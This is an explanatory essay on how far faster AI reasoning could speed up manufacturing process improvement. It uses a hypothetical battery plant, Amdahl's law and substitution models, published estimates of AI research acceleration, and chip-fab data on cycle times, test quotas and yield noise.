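# How far faster thinking by AI can speed up improvement in manufacturing

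## What process improvement is and what faster thinking could change

A process improvement is a change in how a factory makes a product that lowers its cost, raises its quality, shortens its production time or increases the share of units without defects. The change may be as large as a new kind of machine or as small as a different drying temperature. The cognitive part of the work is diagnosing faults, designing changes, analysing measurements, planning trials and instructing operators. The rest is handling materials and running machines. AI systems already do some of the cognitive work, and they may come to do it many times faster and more cheaply than engineers can. A furnace run, a chemical reaction or a durability test would still take time. How much faster would factories improve if mainly the thinking sped up?

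In its third month, a hypothetical new lithium-ion battery plant starts 100,000 cells a week, of which 70,000 turn out good enough to sell. Many of the rejects lose charge in storage after their first charging, and nobody yet knows why. Finding the cause and fixing it takes six steps, all of which would be familiar to engineers on a chip production line.

| Step | On the battery line | What mainly sets the pace |
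|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice a fault | Engineers see in the storage records that more cells have lost voltage since a certain week | Thinking, once the measurements exist |
| 2. Find its cause | They compare the histories of good and bad cells, cut some open and find metal particles from a worn blade | Thinking, with some laboratory work |
| 3. Devise a change | They choose a harder blade and stronger suction at the cutter | Thinking |
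| 4. Test it | The plant cuts, assembles, fills, charges and stores a trial batch | Matter and machines |
| 5. Qualify it | The plant repeats the batch, charges and drains cells hundreds of times, and sends samples to the customer | Matter and machines, and other people's approval |
| 6. Run it at full rate | Fitters convert every cutter, operators learn the new routine, and engineers watch for side effects | Machines, deliveries of parts, and training |

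In real plants, these steps mix thinking with physical work and waiting. Engineers can notice the fault only after cells have sat in storage long enough to show it, and a diagnosis may depend on one microscope. Testing also involves thinking, because someone must choose the trial and interpret the result. A test round is one pass of choosing a change, trying it on real equipment and interpreting the result. After a disappointing round, the engineers go back to look for another cause or remedy.

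The line between thinking and testing also moves over time. *Can Artificial Intelligence Accelerate Technological Progress?* (Nelson, Olugbade and colleagues, 2025) describes technological progress in general as a loop much like this one: people vary a practice, try the variant and judge whether it serves them better. The paper takes the idea of "vicarious trial", a cheap stand-in for the real thing, from Walter Vincenti's work on aeronautical engineering. Aircraft designers once had to fly a new wing section to learn how it behaved. Later they tested scale models in wind tunnels, and later still they ran calculations, which replaced some of the physical testing. These stand-ins helped designers choose which designs to fly, but they still flew prototypes, because no one trusts an aircraft until it has flown and landed safely many times.

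### Yield, ramp, cycle time and the experience curve

Yield is the share of units started that come out good, here 70%. If the new blade raises it to 90%, the plant sells 29% more cells from the same machines and uses 22% less material per good cell. The ramp is the period when a new product or plant goes from its first units to full-rate production. Low yield and slow running both limit output during a ramp, so a faster loop would be worth most to the owner then.

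A test round takes at least one cycle time, which is the time a unit or test batch needs to pass through the process. If a trial batch of cells needs three weeks from cutting to the end of storage, the plant can run at most 17 rounds a year in sequence, even if the engineers choose the next change as soon as they see the last result. The plant can fit in more trials by running them in parallel, if it has spare equipment and the next trial does not depend on the outcome of the last.

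Over longer periods, manufacturers track cost with the experience curve, the observed pattern that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published it in 1936, hence its other name, Wright's law. In symbols:

C = C0 · X^(−b)

X is the number of units made since the start, C is the cost of the latest unit, C0 is the cost of the first, and b sets how steeply cost falls. When X doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). If the learning rate is 20%, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. At that rate, a cell that cost $10 when the plant had made a million would cost $8 at two million, $6.40 at four million and $5.12 at eight million. Each further 20% drop in cost takes twice as many additional cells as the previous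 one.

Halving the cost takes 1/b doublings, or about 3.1 at a learning rate of 20%. The number varies widely by industry. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, collects published estimates of how many times production had to double to halve the cost: 1 to 2.5 times in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy industries, and 1 to 10 in chemicals. These figures correspond to learning rates from 50% down to about 7%.

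The formula does not include time, so how much cost falls in a year depends on both b and how quickly cumulative output grows. With a learning rate of 20%, a plant that doubles its cumulative output every two years cuts its unit cost by about 11% a year. A plant that learns just as much from each cell but takes six years to double its cumulative output cuts its unit cost by less than 4% a year.

### Better methods, more factories, and two kinds of gain

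A company can raise output without improving anything. If the battery maker builds a second plant identical to its first, it doubles both its output and its scrap. The doubling time measures this kind of growth. It is the time a quantity such as annual output or the stock of machines takes to double. Forethought gives a simple example in which a billion dollars' worth of factories produces half a billion dollars' worth of new factories and machines a year, so the stock can double in about two years without any engineer learning anything new.

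Much of the writing on AI and industry is about this copying. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays, estimates how fast an economy could grow once machines do all the labour but production methods stay as they are now. It uses government input-output tables, which record what every industry needs from the others, to calculate how quickly the stock of physical capital could reproduce itself. The second part covers the transition from today's economy and finds that energy production could double within about four years of full automation, but not within two. Robots are physical objects and can't be copied like software, so Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimate production rates from the time it takes to build factories and the supply of components.

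A short doubling time is therefore not evidence of rapid process improvement, or vice versa, though each can contribute to the other. Building more factories raises cumulative output, which moves an industry along its experience curve, and a better method makes the next factory cheaper to build or more productive once it runs. Published figures sometimes combine the two. Forethought estimates that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three factors: about 2 for more productive workers, about 3 for better-run organisations, and about 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs once AI does their old ones. The last factor reflects additional workers rather than process improvement. Without it the product is 6, and even that is a guess based on present-day gaps between average and top performers.

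Better methods can reduce unit cost in two ways, by lowering C0 or by raising b. Suppose again that cumulative output doubles every two years and that the learning rate is 20%. In plant A, AI systems search the records and find savings the engineers had overlooked. These cut the unit cost by 30% at once, after which the old learning rate resumes. C0 has fallen and b is unchanged, so plant A has made a one-time gain equal to a little over three years of ordinary progress. In plant B there are no overlooked savings, but the engineers now learn more from every unit and every test, so b doubles and cost falls by 36% with each doubling of output. Plant A has the lower cost after one year, but plant B catches up after a little over three years and then pulls further ahead for as long as the higher b lasts. There is disagreement about which of these effects AI would have in real factories.

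### What AI does in research in 2026

The best-documented case of AI speeding up research is in the AI industry itself. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anjaly Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

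In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

One of Anthropic's tests closely resembles a small process-improvement loop. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the average speed-up was about threefold for the best model of May 2025 and about 52-fold for the best model of April 2026, while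 a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Each test round happens entirely inside a computer and ends with a clear score, so nobody has to fit a blade or store a cell for three weeks to get a result.

Speeding up tasks does not speed up a company by the same amount. In July 2026 Anthropic concluded in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document on abilities and risks released with a new model) that the model did not cross its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration attributable to AI. Later evidence suggests a larger effect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8),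 as quoted in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, a figure that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports along with its doubts. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the "dramatic" threshold now looks crossed, according to a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

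That assessment shows a gap between individual and company-wide gains that may interest a factory owner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that their productivity with the newest internal model was around 12 times what it would be without AI, yet the company's measured progress only about doubled its pace. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the staff compared themselves with having no AI at all, whereas METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when they already had some. METR also treats the polls as very weak evidence and points out that one person's speed-up is not the whole company's. But OpenAI also expects a gap of some kind, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck that limits the overall pace. Computing power for experiments is a further limit.

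Anthropic and OpenAI report the index, the "intern" and the coding results about themselves. METR is independent of Anthropic but used the company's data, and it discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, as Ben Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The main limitation is that the work is digital, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic says the pace of chip fabrication, a manufacturing process, is one of the things that might hold back AI progress.

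Evidence from closer to the factory floor is more limited. Nelson and colleagues interviewed 32 academic researchers in manufacturing and materials science at American universities about their use of AI and machine learning. The researchers used these tools mostly to model materials and production processes, and said this saved time and money in the search for good designs. They also found the tools unreliable where dense data did not already exist, as is usual for a new production line. The sample included only researchers who had used AI or machine learning, and no engineers who run plants.

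Predictions of AI's effect on manufacturing differ widely. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI directing human workers could increase physical output tenfold within a few years, and that robots could then double their own number about once a year. Nelson and colleagues see AI so far as one more tool for refining existing products and processes. In their view, conventional experiments are still essential and the gains depend on testing capacity. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most economists expect an AI-driven economy to grow by a few percentage points at best.

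## How much total speed rises when only the thinking gets faster

Suppose, for illustration, that one test round at the battery plant takes 20 weeks. The equipment stands idle for 8 of those weeks while engineers study the last result, choose a change and plan the trial. The other 12 weeks go on the physical work of making parts, running the trial batch, storing the cells and measuring them. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the 8 weeks shrink to 0.8 and the round takes 12.8 weeks, so the plant completes rounds 1.56 times as fast (20/12.8). Thinking a hundred times faster raises this to 1.66. If the thinking took no time, the round would still take 12 weeks, and the plant would complete rounds 1.67 times as fast.

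To write this generally, let s be the share of the original time that goes on thinking (here 0.4) and a the factor by which thinking speeds up. A round that used to take one unit of time now takes (1−s) for the physical work plus s/a for the thinking. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1/((1−s) + s/a)

This is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe computers with many processors. Adding processors speeds up the parts of a program that can run in parallel, but not the parts that must run in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people who work with AI. There, the slow part is human judgment on unfamiliar decisions, and physical processes such as clinical trials add further delay.

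As a grows, s/a approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1−s). Faster thinking can therefore make a plant at most 1.67 times as fast if thinking takes up 40% of each round, and at most five times as fast if it takes up 80%. For a tenfold gain, thinking would have to take up 90% of the round. Most of the benefit comes from the first increases in thinking speed. In the 40% case, going from tenfold to a hundredfold faster thinking adds only about 6% to the plant's speed.

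Faster thinking shortens a round only when the equipment has to wait for that thinking. If the engineers do half of their 8 weeks of analysis while the trial cells are in storage, the round takes 16 weeks before any speedup. Tenfold faster thinking cuts the other 4 weeks of analysis to 0.4, so the round takes 12.4 weeks and is only 1.29 times as fast.

### Whether thinking can replace testing

Amdahl's law assumes that the plant still has to do all of the old physical work, but better thinking might remove some of it. A good simulation could make a trial unnecessary, or a careful analysis could let engineers learn as much from one batch as they used to learn from two. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how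 soon?* illustrates complements with a cotton mill whose packaging machine already runs at its limit. Automating the weaving saves money, but the mill can't ship any more cloth.

A more general formula allows for both possibilities:

S = [s·a^ρ + (1−s)]^(1/ρ)

The new parameter ρ measures how easily thinking replaces testing. It is related to the elasticity of substitution σ by σ = 1/(1−ρ), so a higher ρ means easier replacement. When ρ = −1, a^ρ is 1/a and the outer power takes the reciprocal of the bracket, which gives Amdahl's law again. When ρ is close to 0, a^ρ is close to 1 + ρ·ln a, so the bracket is close to 1 + sρ·ln a. Raised to the power 1/ρ, this approaches a^s as ρ approaches 0. Economists call this limit the Cobb–Douglas form.

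With s kept at 0.4, the results are as follows.

| ρ | σ | What it means on the battery line | Speed-up at a = 10 | Speed-up at a = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards −∞ | 0 | The test equipment is already busy all the time, and no test is dispensable | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | Amdahl's law: the equipment waits for the engineers, and no test is dispensable | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
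| −0.5 | 0.67 | Thinking replaces a little testing | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Towards 0 | 1 | Thinking replaces a good deal of testing | 2.5 | 6.3 | None |
| 1 | Infinite | Thinking can replace testing altogether | 4.6 | 40.6 | None |

At a = 100, the increase in total speed ranges from none to a factor of 40 depending on ρ, although the share of thinking is the same in every row. Whether AI makes engineers' thinking ten or a hundred times faster matters a great deal if ρ is above zero, but much less than the value of ρ itself if ρ is below zero.

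Published estimates of the exponent on thinking for research in general differ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the Cobb–Douglas form to technological progress as a whole and sets the exponent at 0.7, because labour accounts for around 70% of American spending on research and development. With that exponent, making thinking ten times faster would make progress about five times faster if nothing else changed. But some of that labour is technicians handling samples and equipment, which is not thinking. The paper acknowledges that cognitive work and human labour differ, but argues that the estimate need not fall, because AI could also take over some work that now counts as non-labour spending.

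Inference Magazine, by contrast, quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the company's Gemini programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times more computing power. In a Cobb–Douglas formula whose exponents add up to one, that implies an exponent of about 0.7 for experiments and 0.3 for thinking. Tenfold thinking would then only double the pace. Both estimates are rough, and neither comes from a factory, but they show how much the total speedup depends on the exponent for thinking, which nobody has established precisely.

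*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to estimate σ directly for AI research, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. Computing power for experiments corresponds here to the battery plant's test equipment. In the main version of the model, researchers' thinking and computing power are strong substitutes. In a second version, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is about zero, as in the top row of the table. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls these findings inconclusive and suggests better ways to estimate σ. Laboratories could give teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. A cheaper way is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. A plant manager could answer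 the same questions about engineers and test equipment.

The clearest way for thinking to replace testing is to cut the number of rounds. Suppose that solving a fault at the battery plant normally takes six rounds of 20 weeks, or 120 weeks. With tenfold faster thinking and the same six rounds, it takes 76.8 weeks, which is the 1.56 speed-up given by Amdahl's law. If the engineers also choose better trials and need only three rounds, it takes 38.4 weeks and the speed-up is 3.1. Halving the rounds would double the speed even if thinking got no faster, so in this example choosing better trials helps more than thinking ten times faster.

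The halving of the number of rounds is an assumption, and the speed-up depends heavily on whether that number can fall further. In the general formula, a speed-up of 3.1 at a = 10 corresponds to a ρ of about one third, and the same ρ would give a speed-up of 15 at a = 100. But if fixing the fault takes at least three rounds, extra intelligence cannot bring the total below 36 weeks, and the speed-up cannot exceed 3.3.

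### The marginal returns to intelligence

There is probably some such minimum. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that experiments and hardware designs take time and need an "irreducible" number of iterations to learn what nobody can work out by logic. In the essay's example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it is out of planes. Amodei applied this economic reasoning to AI, asking what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

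His list, which he calls a guess, has five entries. The first is the speed of the outside world, which includes hardware and materials science as well as living cells and animals. Storing battery cells for three weeks belongs here. The second is the need for data. If the plant never recorded which blade cut which cell, a cleverer analyst can't recover that from the records. The third is intrinsic complexity, since some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. The fourth is constraints from humans, such as laws and people's reluctance to change their habits. The fifth is the laws of physics.

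Amodei expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" at first, with some of these limits loosening as AI develops faster experimental methods or builds better instruments. For biology, he predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold acceleration, and he is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one. He mentions manufacturing among the fields that stand to benefit but gives no estimate for it. His case for biology also relies on many important discoveries being independent of one another, so that researchers can pursue them at the same time. That may be less true of a new production line, where a second fault can stay hidden until engineers have fixed the first.

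Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, put Amodei's question into mathematical form in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). His model treats research as a large set of tasks, some performed by people and the rest by machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. How much AI accelerates progress depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks, which the parameter θ measures. At θ = 1, progress depends on the ordinary average of the output of all tasks, so excellent work on one makes up for poor work on another. Jones assumes that θ is negative, so the weakest tasks hold back overall progress.

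The research team in the model has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks so as to progress as fast as possible. Let s now be the share of the budget that goes on machines, and a the factor by which machines become more productive. In this notation, Jones's result is:

S = [s·a^(−b) + (1−s)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ−1)

Jones's formula has the same form as the general formula above, with ρ = −b. He mostly uses θ = −1, which makes b = 1/2 and ρ = −1/2. He points out that combining task speeds with θ = −1 would normally give Amdahl's law, but his researchers can also move money between tasks. When machines get cheaper to use, the team spends the savings on the tasks that are slowing it down. Even with the most severe bottlenecks, where only the weakest task counts, the formula gives Amdahl's law, with shares of spending in place of shares of time.

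Jones's model measures progress per dollar, whereas plant managers often care more about progress per week while they are ramping up production. Money saved on analysis can buy a second test rig, but it can't shorten the three weeks that a cell spends in storage. The model is therefore somewhat optimistic for these plants.

Jones measures the marginal returns to intelligence by how much a 1% rise in machine productivity speeds up progress. The speedup is s%, where s is the machines' share of research spending. Labour accounts for around two thirds of research spending in American and international statistics, so s is at most about one third. Jones thinks the part that AI could affect is smaller, since the non-labour share includes buildings and materials. The return also falls as machines improve, because the team needs to spend less of its budget on them.

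For large improvements, Jones works out the ceilings. These assume θ = −1 and s = 1/3.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| AI alone, if it performs half of the machines' present tasks | 1.44 |
| All machines, at their present tasks | 2.25 |
| All machines, after they take over a quarter of people's tasks | 4 |
| All machines, after they take over 90% of people's tasks | 225 |

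The last figure shows why Jones considers the range of tasks that AI can do more important than how well it does them. For a tenfold acceleration, AI would have to take over about half of what human researchers do, however capable it was. If it took over 80%, a tenfold rise in machine productivity would be enough. By this reasoning, an AI system that diagnoses faults, plans trials, writes work instructions and handles the qualification paperwork would be more useful to a plant than one that is unbeatable at diagnosis alone. But the figure of 225 also requires every furnace and microscope to become infinitely productive, and Jones notes that such multiples are harder to reach if AI accounts for only some of the machines' tasks. If thinking made up 40% of the battery plant's development budget and nothing else changed, his formula would give a speed-up of 1.9 at a = 10 and at most 2.8 however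 large a became, as in the middle row of the earlier table.

The choice of θ = −1 rests mainly on a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it negative in every one, with a median of about −1. The study compared research teams made up of different people, so it is only indirect evidence on how AI combines with test equipment. Jones also supports the choice with examples from experience. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning AI system that predicts protein structures, has not by itself sped up drug design as a whole very much.

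His multiples apply to the first jump in the pace of progress. If each advance makes the next one harder to find, later gains are smaller.

### Separate ceilings for thinking and for physical work

AI could also speed up physical work by controlling robots and laboratory equipment. A study of medical research puts separate numbers on the two kinds of acceleration. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. From the upper part of the range they took ceilings for highly capable future AI: 100 times faster for cognitive tasks and 25 times faster for physical ones. They treat some time as fixed, such as the time that cells need to grow:

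Total time = compressible time / acceleration + incompressible time

The study's worked example is a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of biological waiting. If only the thinking reaches its maximum speed, the project takes 12.2 months, a speed-up of about 3. This is Amdahl's law with s equal to two thirds. If only the laboratory work reaches its maximum speed, the project still takes 27.4 months. If both do, it takes 3.6 months, 3 of them biological waiting, and the speed-up is 10. For AI as it was in 2025, the study assumes that both kinds of work go twice as fast, which shortens the project to 19.5 months.

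Eight senior biomedical researchers compared the ceilings with projects they had led, and most thought the ones relevant here were too high. All seven who rated experiment design thought the hundredfold figure was an overestimate, as did seven of the eight who rated devising hypotheses. Seven of eight also thought the 25-fold figure for running experiments was too high. The sample is small, but these researchers know first-hand how long such work takes.

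The method also works well for factories. Engineers can divide a test round into thinking, physical work that automation could shorten, and waiting that nothing can shorten, then apply a different speed-up factor to each. In the 20-week example, suppose 4 of the 12 physical weeks are storage time and automation halves the other 8. With tenfold faster thinking, the round then takes 0.8 + 4 + 4 = 8.8 weeks, a speed-up of 2.3 instead of the 1.56 from faster thinking alone.

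The study's numbers apply less well to manufacturing. Its cognitive tasks include writing papers and getting them through peer review, which have no close counterpart on a production line, although qualification also involves documents and other people's approval. The physical speed-ups come largely from laboratories that replaced manual work with robots, which handle many samples at once and work through the night. In one case, a robotic system ran 688 chemistry experiments in 8 days, where a person would have needed about half a day for each. Mass-production lines often have robots and night shifts already, so AI can add less speed this way. Development laboratories and pilot lines, which make small trial batches, may have more room for it.

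### Shares that change as the work changes

All of these calculations use the split between thinking and physical work from before AI arrives. That can understate the gain, because companies reorganise their work to make more use of whatever has become faster. If thinking takes almost no time, it makes sense to simulate a process in far more detail than engineers could before, and to run physical trials only where the simulation leaves doubt. Suppose the battery plant replaces 6 of its 12 weeks of physical work with calculation that would have taken 6 weeks without AI, and AI does this ten times faster too. The round then takes 6 weeks of physical work and 1.4 weeks of thinking, or 7.4 weeks in total, and the speed-up is 2.7. The ceiling doubles from 1.67 to 3.3.

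*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model of AI research in which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by a set percentage for every 1% improvement in technology. The tasks remain complements, so those AI can't yet do still hold back the rest, even as their share falls. In a manufacturing version of the model, the share of improvement work that needs physical tests would shrink as simulations get better.

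Companies might also use faster thinking to do more rather than to finish sooner. Liang cites Gustafson's law, a 1988 answer to Amdahl based on the observation that people tend to give faster computers bigger problems. Engineers at the battery plant could investigate fifty faults at a time instead of five. Each fix would take about as long as before, but the plant would make many more fixes a year if it had enough equipment to test them. Inference Magazine expects that the most likely limit on AI-automated research in chips, robotics and medicine will be how many experiments laboratories can run.

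The argument for keeping the shares fixed is that only today's shares can be measured. Hebenstreit and colleagues left out the possibility that simulations will replace laboratory experiments, or that AI will reduce the number of experiments, because such changes are hard to predict. They accept that this lowers their estimates but argue that it makes them more robust. Reorganising work around new tools can also create new tasks for people. Jones refers to a discussion by the economist Bronwyn Hall, who finds that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics while people continued to do a large share of the important ones.

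Reorganisation may take a long time, too. According to Inference Magazine, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the United States until 1920. A company estimating AI's effect on its next ramp can reasonably start from its current shares of time and treat gains from reorganisation as a possible extra.

Even the present shares are uncertain for manufacturing. The two thirds in the biomedical example describes a hypothetical project, the experts' figure of 73% comes from eight people's recollections, and the labour share of research spending includes manual work as well as thinking. If the battery plant's engineers held up the equipment for 20% of each round instead of 40%, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would be 1.25 times, and at 60% it would be 2.5 times. A plant could measure its own share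 by recording how long the equipment sat idle in each test round while someone decided what to try next.

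## Physical tests and how far AI can reduce them

The 12 weeks of physical work in the battery plant's test round include several kinds of waiting, and AI can shorten some of them far more than others. Waits are especially long in chip plants. A chip begins on a blank silicon wafer, which goes through several hundred steps that deposit, pattern and etch thin layers. The trade site EMSNow reports that this takes about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Assembly, packaging and final testing can add another 6 weeks. If engineers change an early step and judge the change by the yield of finished wafers, they can therefore complete about four rounds a year one after another, or fewer than three if each round takes 20 weeks.

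For much of this time the wafers are waiting for a machine. Chip engineers can send an urgent experimental batch, called a "hot lot", to the front of the queue at every step. *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* (Bohn and Lapré, 2011) reports that this roughly halves the time to a result, which implies that ordinary batches spend at least half their time waiting. Better scheduling could recover some of that time, and scheduling is cognitive work. But every hot lot delays the ordinary ones, so a plant can't treat all its batches as urgent. Even a hot lot generally takes more than a month.

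Ageing tests leave less room for scheduling. If a battery cell has to survive 1,000 charges, and each charge and discharge together take four hours, the test lasts 167 days. Testing a hundred cells at once shows how much they vary but gives the answer no sooner. Engineers often speed up ageing with heat. For many kinds of wear, the Arrhenius formula from chemistry gives the acceleration:

A = exp[(E/k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

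Temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly heat speeds up wear. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C, so a 1,000-hour test, about six weeks, produces as much wear as nearly nine years of use at 55 °C. A hotter test would be shorter, but above some temperature the chip starts to fail in ways it never would in use. AI could help engineers work out which kind of wear matters and how hot the test can safely be, but once they have chosen the temperature, the length of the test is fixed.

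Tests also use machines that production needs. Bohn and Lapré describe chip plants that ration experiments by quota. A development project might get five normal lots and two hot (high-priority) lots a week, which its engineers divide among their questions. When a chip process is new, the whole line typically runs experiments. The share of the line used for experiments later falls to a quota of perhaps 5%, then to zero near the end of the process's life. The main scarce resources that experiments use are usually engineers' time, production capacity and laboratory-quality measuring equipment. Of these, AI directly saves only engineers' time. In a plant that already fills its quota every week, AI would improve the experiments but not increase their number.

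### Tests in parallel and tests in sequence

A plant with slow cycles can still learn a lot by running many tests at once. According to Bohn and Lapré, one chip plant could have 50 experiments in progress at the same time. If each takes six weeks, the plant completes more than 400 a year. But an engineer who needs each result before planning the next experiment completes only eight or nine.

Engineers can work in parallel on faults at unrelated steps, try several temperatures for the same oven, or repeat a trial to be surer of the result. They can also vary several settings in one planned set of trials and use statistics to separate their effects. But tests have to follow one another when the result of one decides what to test next. To fix an unfamiliar fault in a process with many stages, engineers may first find the step where it arises, then test explanations, try remedies and look for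 side effects, and finally tune the remedy. That takes at least four rounds of testing, however many trials each round contains.

Better diagnosis can shorten such a chain. Suppose that any one of four machines on the battery line could be shedding the metal particles, and that checking one machine takes a round. Engineers who check them in random order confirm the source after 2.5 rounds on average. If an AI system identifies the likely machine from the records and is right 80% of the time, the average falls to 1.4 rounds. If the plant can spare the equipment, engineers could also check all four machines at once and finish in one round, in which case good diagnosis would save testing capacity rather than time.

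### Noise and the size of a test

Some tests take a long time because yield varies from batch to batch and from wafer to wafer even when nobody changes anything, and this noise can hide a small improvement. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, measured the noise in five chip plants, four belonging to one American company and one to a foreign subcontractor.

The usual experiment in these plants was a split lot. Engineers divided a batch just before the step they wanted to change, treated half the wafers the old way and half the new way, and then processed them together again. Both halves shared whatever else happened to the batch, which removed most of the noise between batches, but variation among wafers within a batch remained. To measure its effect, Bohn drew wafers at random from real production batches, sorted them into two imaginary groups of 12, and calculated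 how often a real improvement of a given size would have looked like no improvement or a loss. For comparison, deciding by coin toss would miss half of all improvements.

| Plant and age of the process | Chance of missing a 3% gain with one batch | Batches needed for a 90% chance of detecting a 1% gain |
|---|---|---|
| A, 1.5 years | 36% | 148 |
| A, 3.5 years | 18.5% | 41 |
| B, unknown | 40.5% | 630 |
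| C, 1 year | 40% | 444 |
| C, 3 years | 28.5% | 184 |
| G, before full approval | 24.5% | 50 |

These small gains matter because most yield improvements after a process's first year are between 0.5% and 3%. At the prices of the time, one extra percentage point of yield on a product running at 500 wafers a week was worth $250,000 to $2.5 million a year. But to detect a 1% gain reliably in the earlier period, plant A would have had to devote seven weeks of that product's output to the experiment.

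Plants A and G made the same product by the same process, yet when G was just starting, it had about half the noise that A had after a year and a half. So the noise didn't come from the technology alone. Plant A later halved its own noise, and the number of batches it needed fell by nearly three quarters. Bohn suggests that early in a ramp, engineers should put reducing noise ahead of raising yield when the two conflict, because noise is greatest when they have most to learn. AI could help trace the variation to particular machines, materials or shifts, and removing each source means later experiments need fewer batches.

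Some changes can't be tried on half a batch. If the battery plant alters the recipe for the slurry that coats its electrodes, a whole mix either has the new recipe or it doesn't. Engineers then have to compare whole batches, and the noise between batches counts in full. A standard formula gives the number of batches for each recipe:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of yield between batches, and δ is the gain the engineers want to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. If σ is 5 points, detecting a gain of 1 point takes 2 × 7.84 × 25, or about 390 batches of each recipe.

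Now suppose a model can predict three quarters of the variance in yield from records of humidity, foil supplier, machine settings and so on. The engineers compare each batch with its own prediction instead of with the general average. Only a quarter of the variance is left, so they need a quarter of the batches, about 98 of each recipe. If the plant makes 40 batches a week and each takes three weeks to pass through, the test takes 8 weeks instead of 23. The test is nearly three times as fast, even though the machines run no faster, because prediction has replaced three quarters of the physical testing.

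The model has to use past batches and inputs that the new recipe doesn't affect. Otherwise, it may attribute the gain the engineers are looking for to something other than the recipe. Further savings are also harder, because to cut the number of batches by another three quarters, the model would have to explain 94% of the original variance, and some of that variance probably comes from things nobody measures. Even a perfect model would not shorten the three-week cycle time.

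Digital businesses have far less trouble with noise. Bohn and Lapré report that Google tested changes to its search site on about 1% of the relevant queries, which could give it a million results in a day, enough to detect an improvement of one part in 10,000. The battery plant would need months of batches to detect an improvement a hundred times as large.

### Quicker signs of the final result

Engineers can save much more time if they don't have to wait for the finished product. Bohn and Lapré give the example of a fault in layer 10 of a 30-layer chip, where each layer takes two days. The engineers save the first 18 days by splitting a batch that has already reached layer 10. Judging the change by the finished chips takes another 42 days, but if they can measure its effect straight after layer 10, they wait only a few days. Measuring early also keeps variation from the 20 later layers out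 of the comparison. Chip designers include special test structures on the wafer for this purpose.

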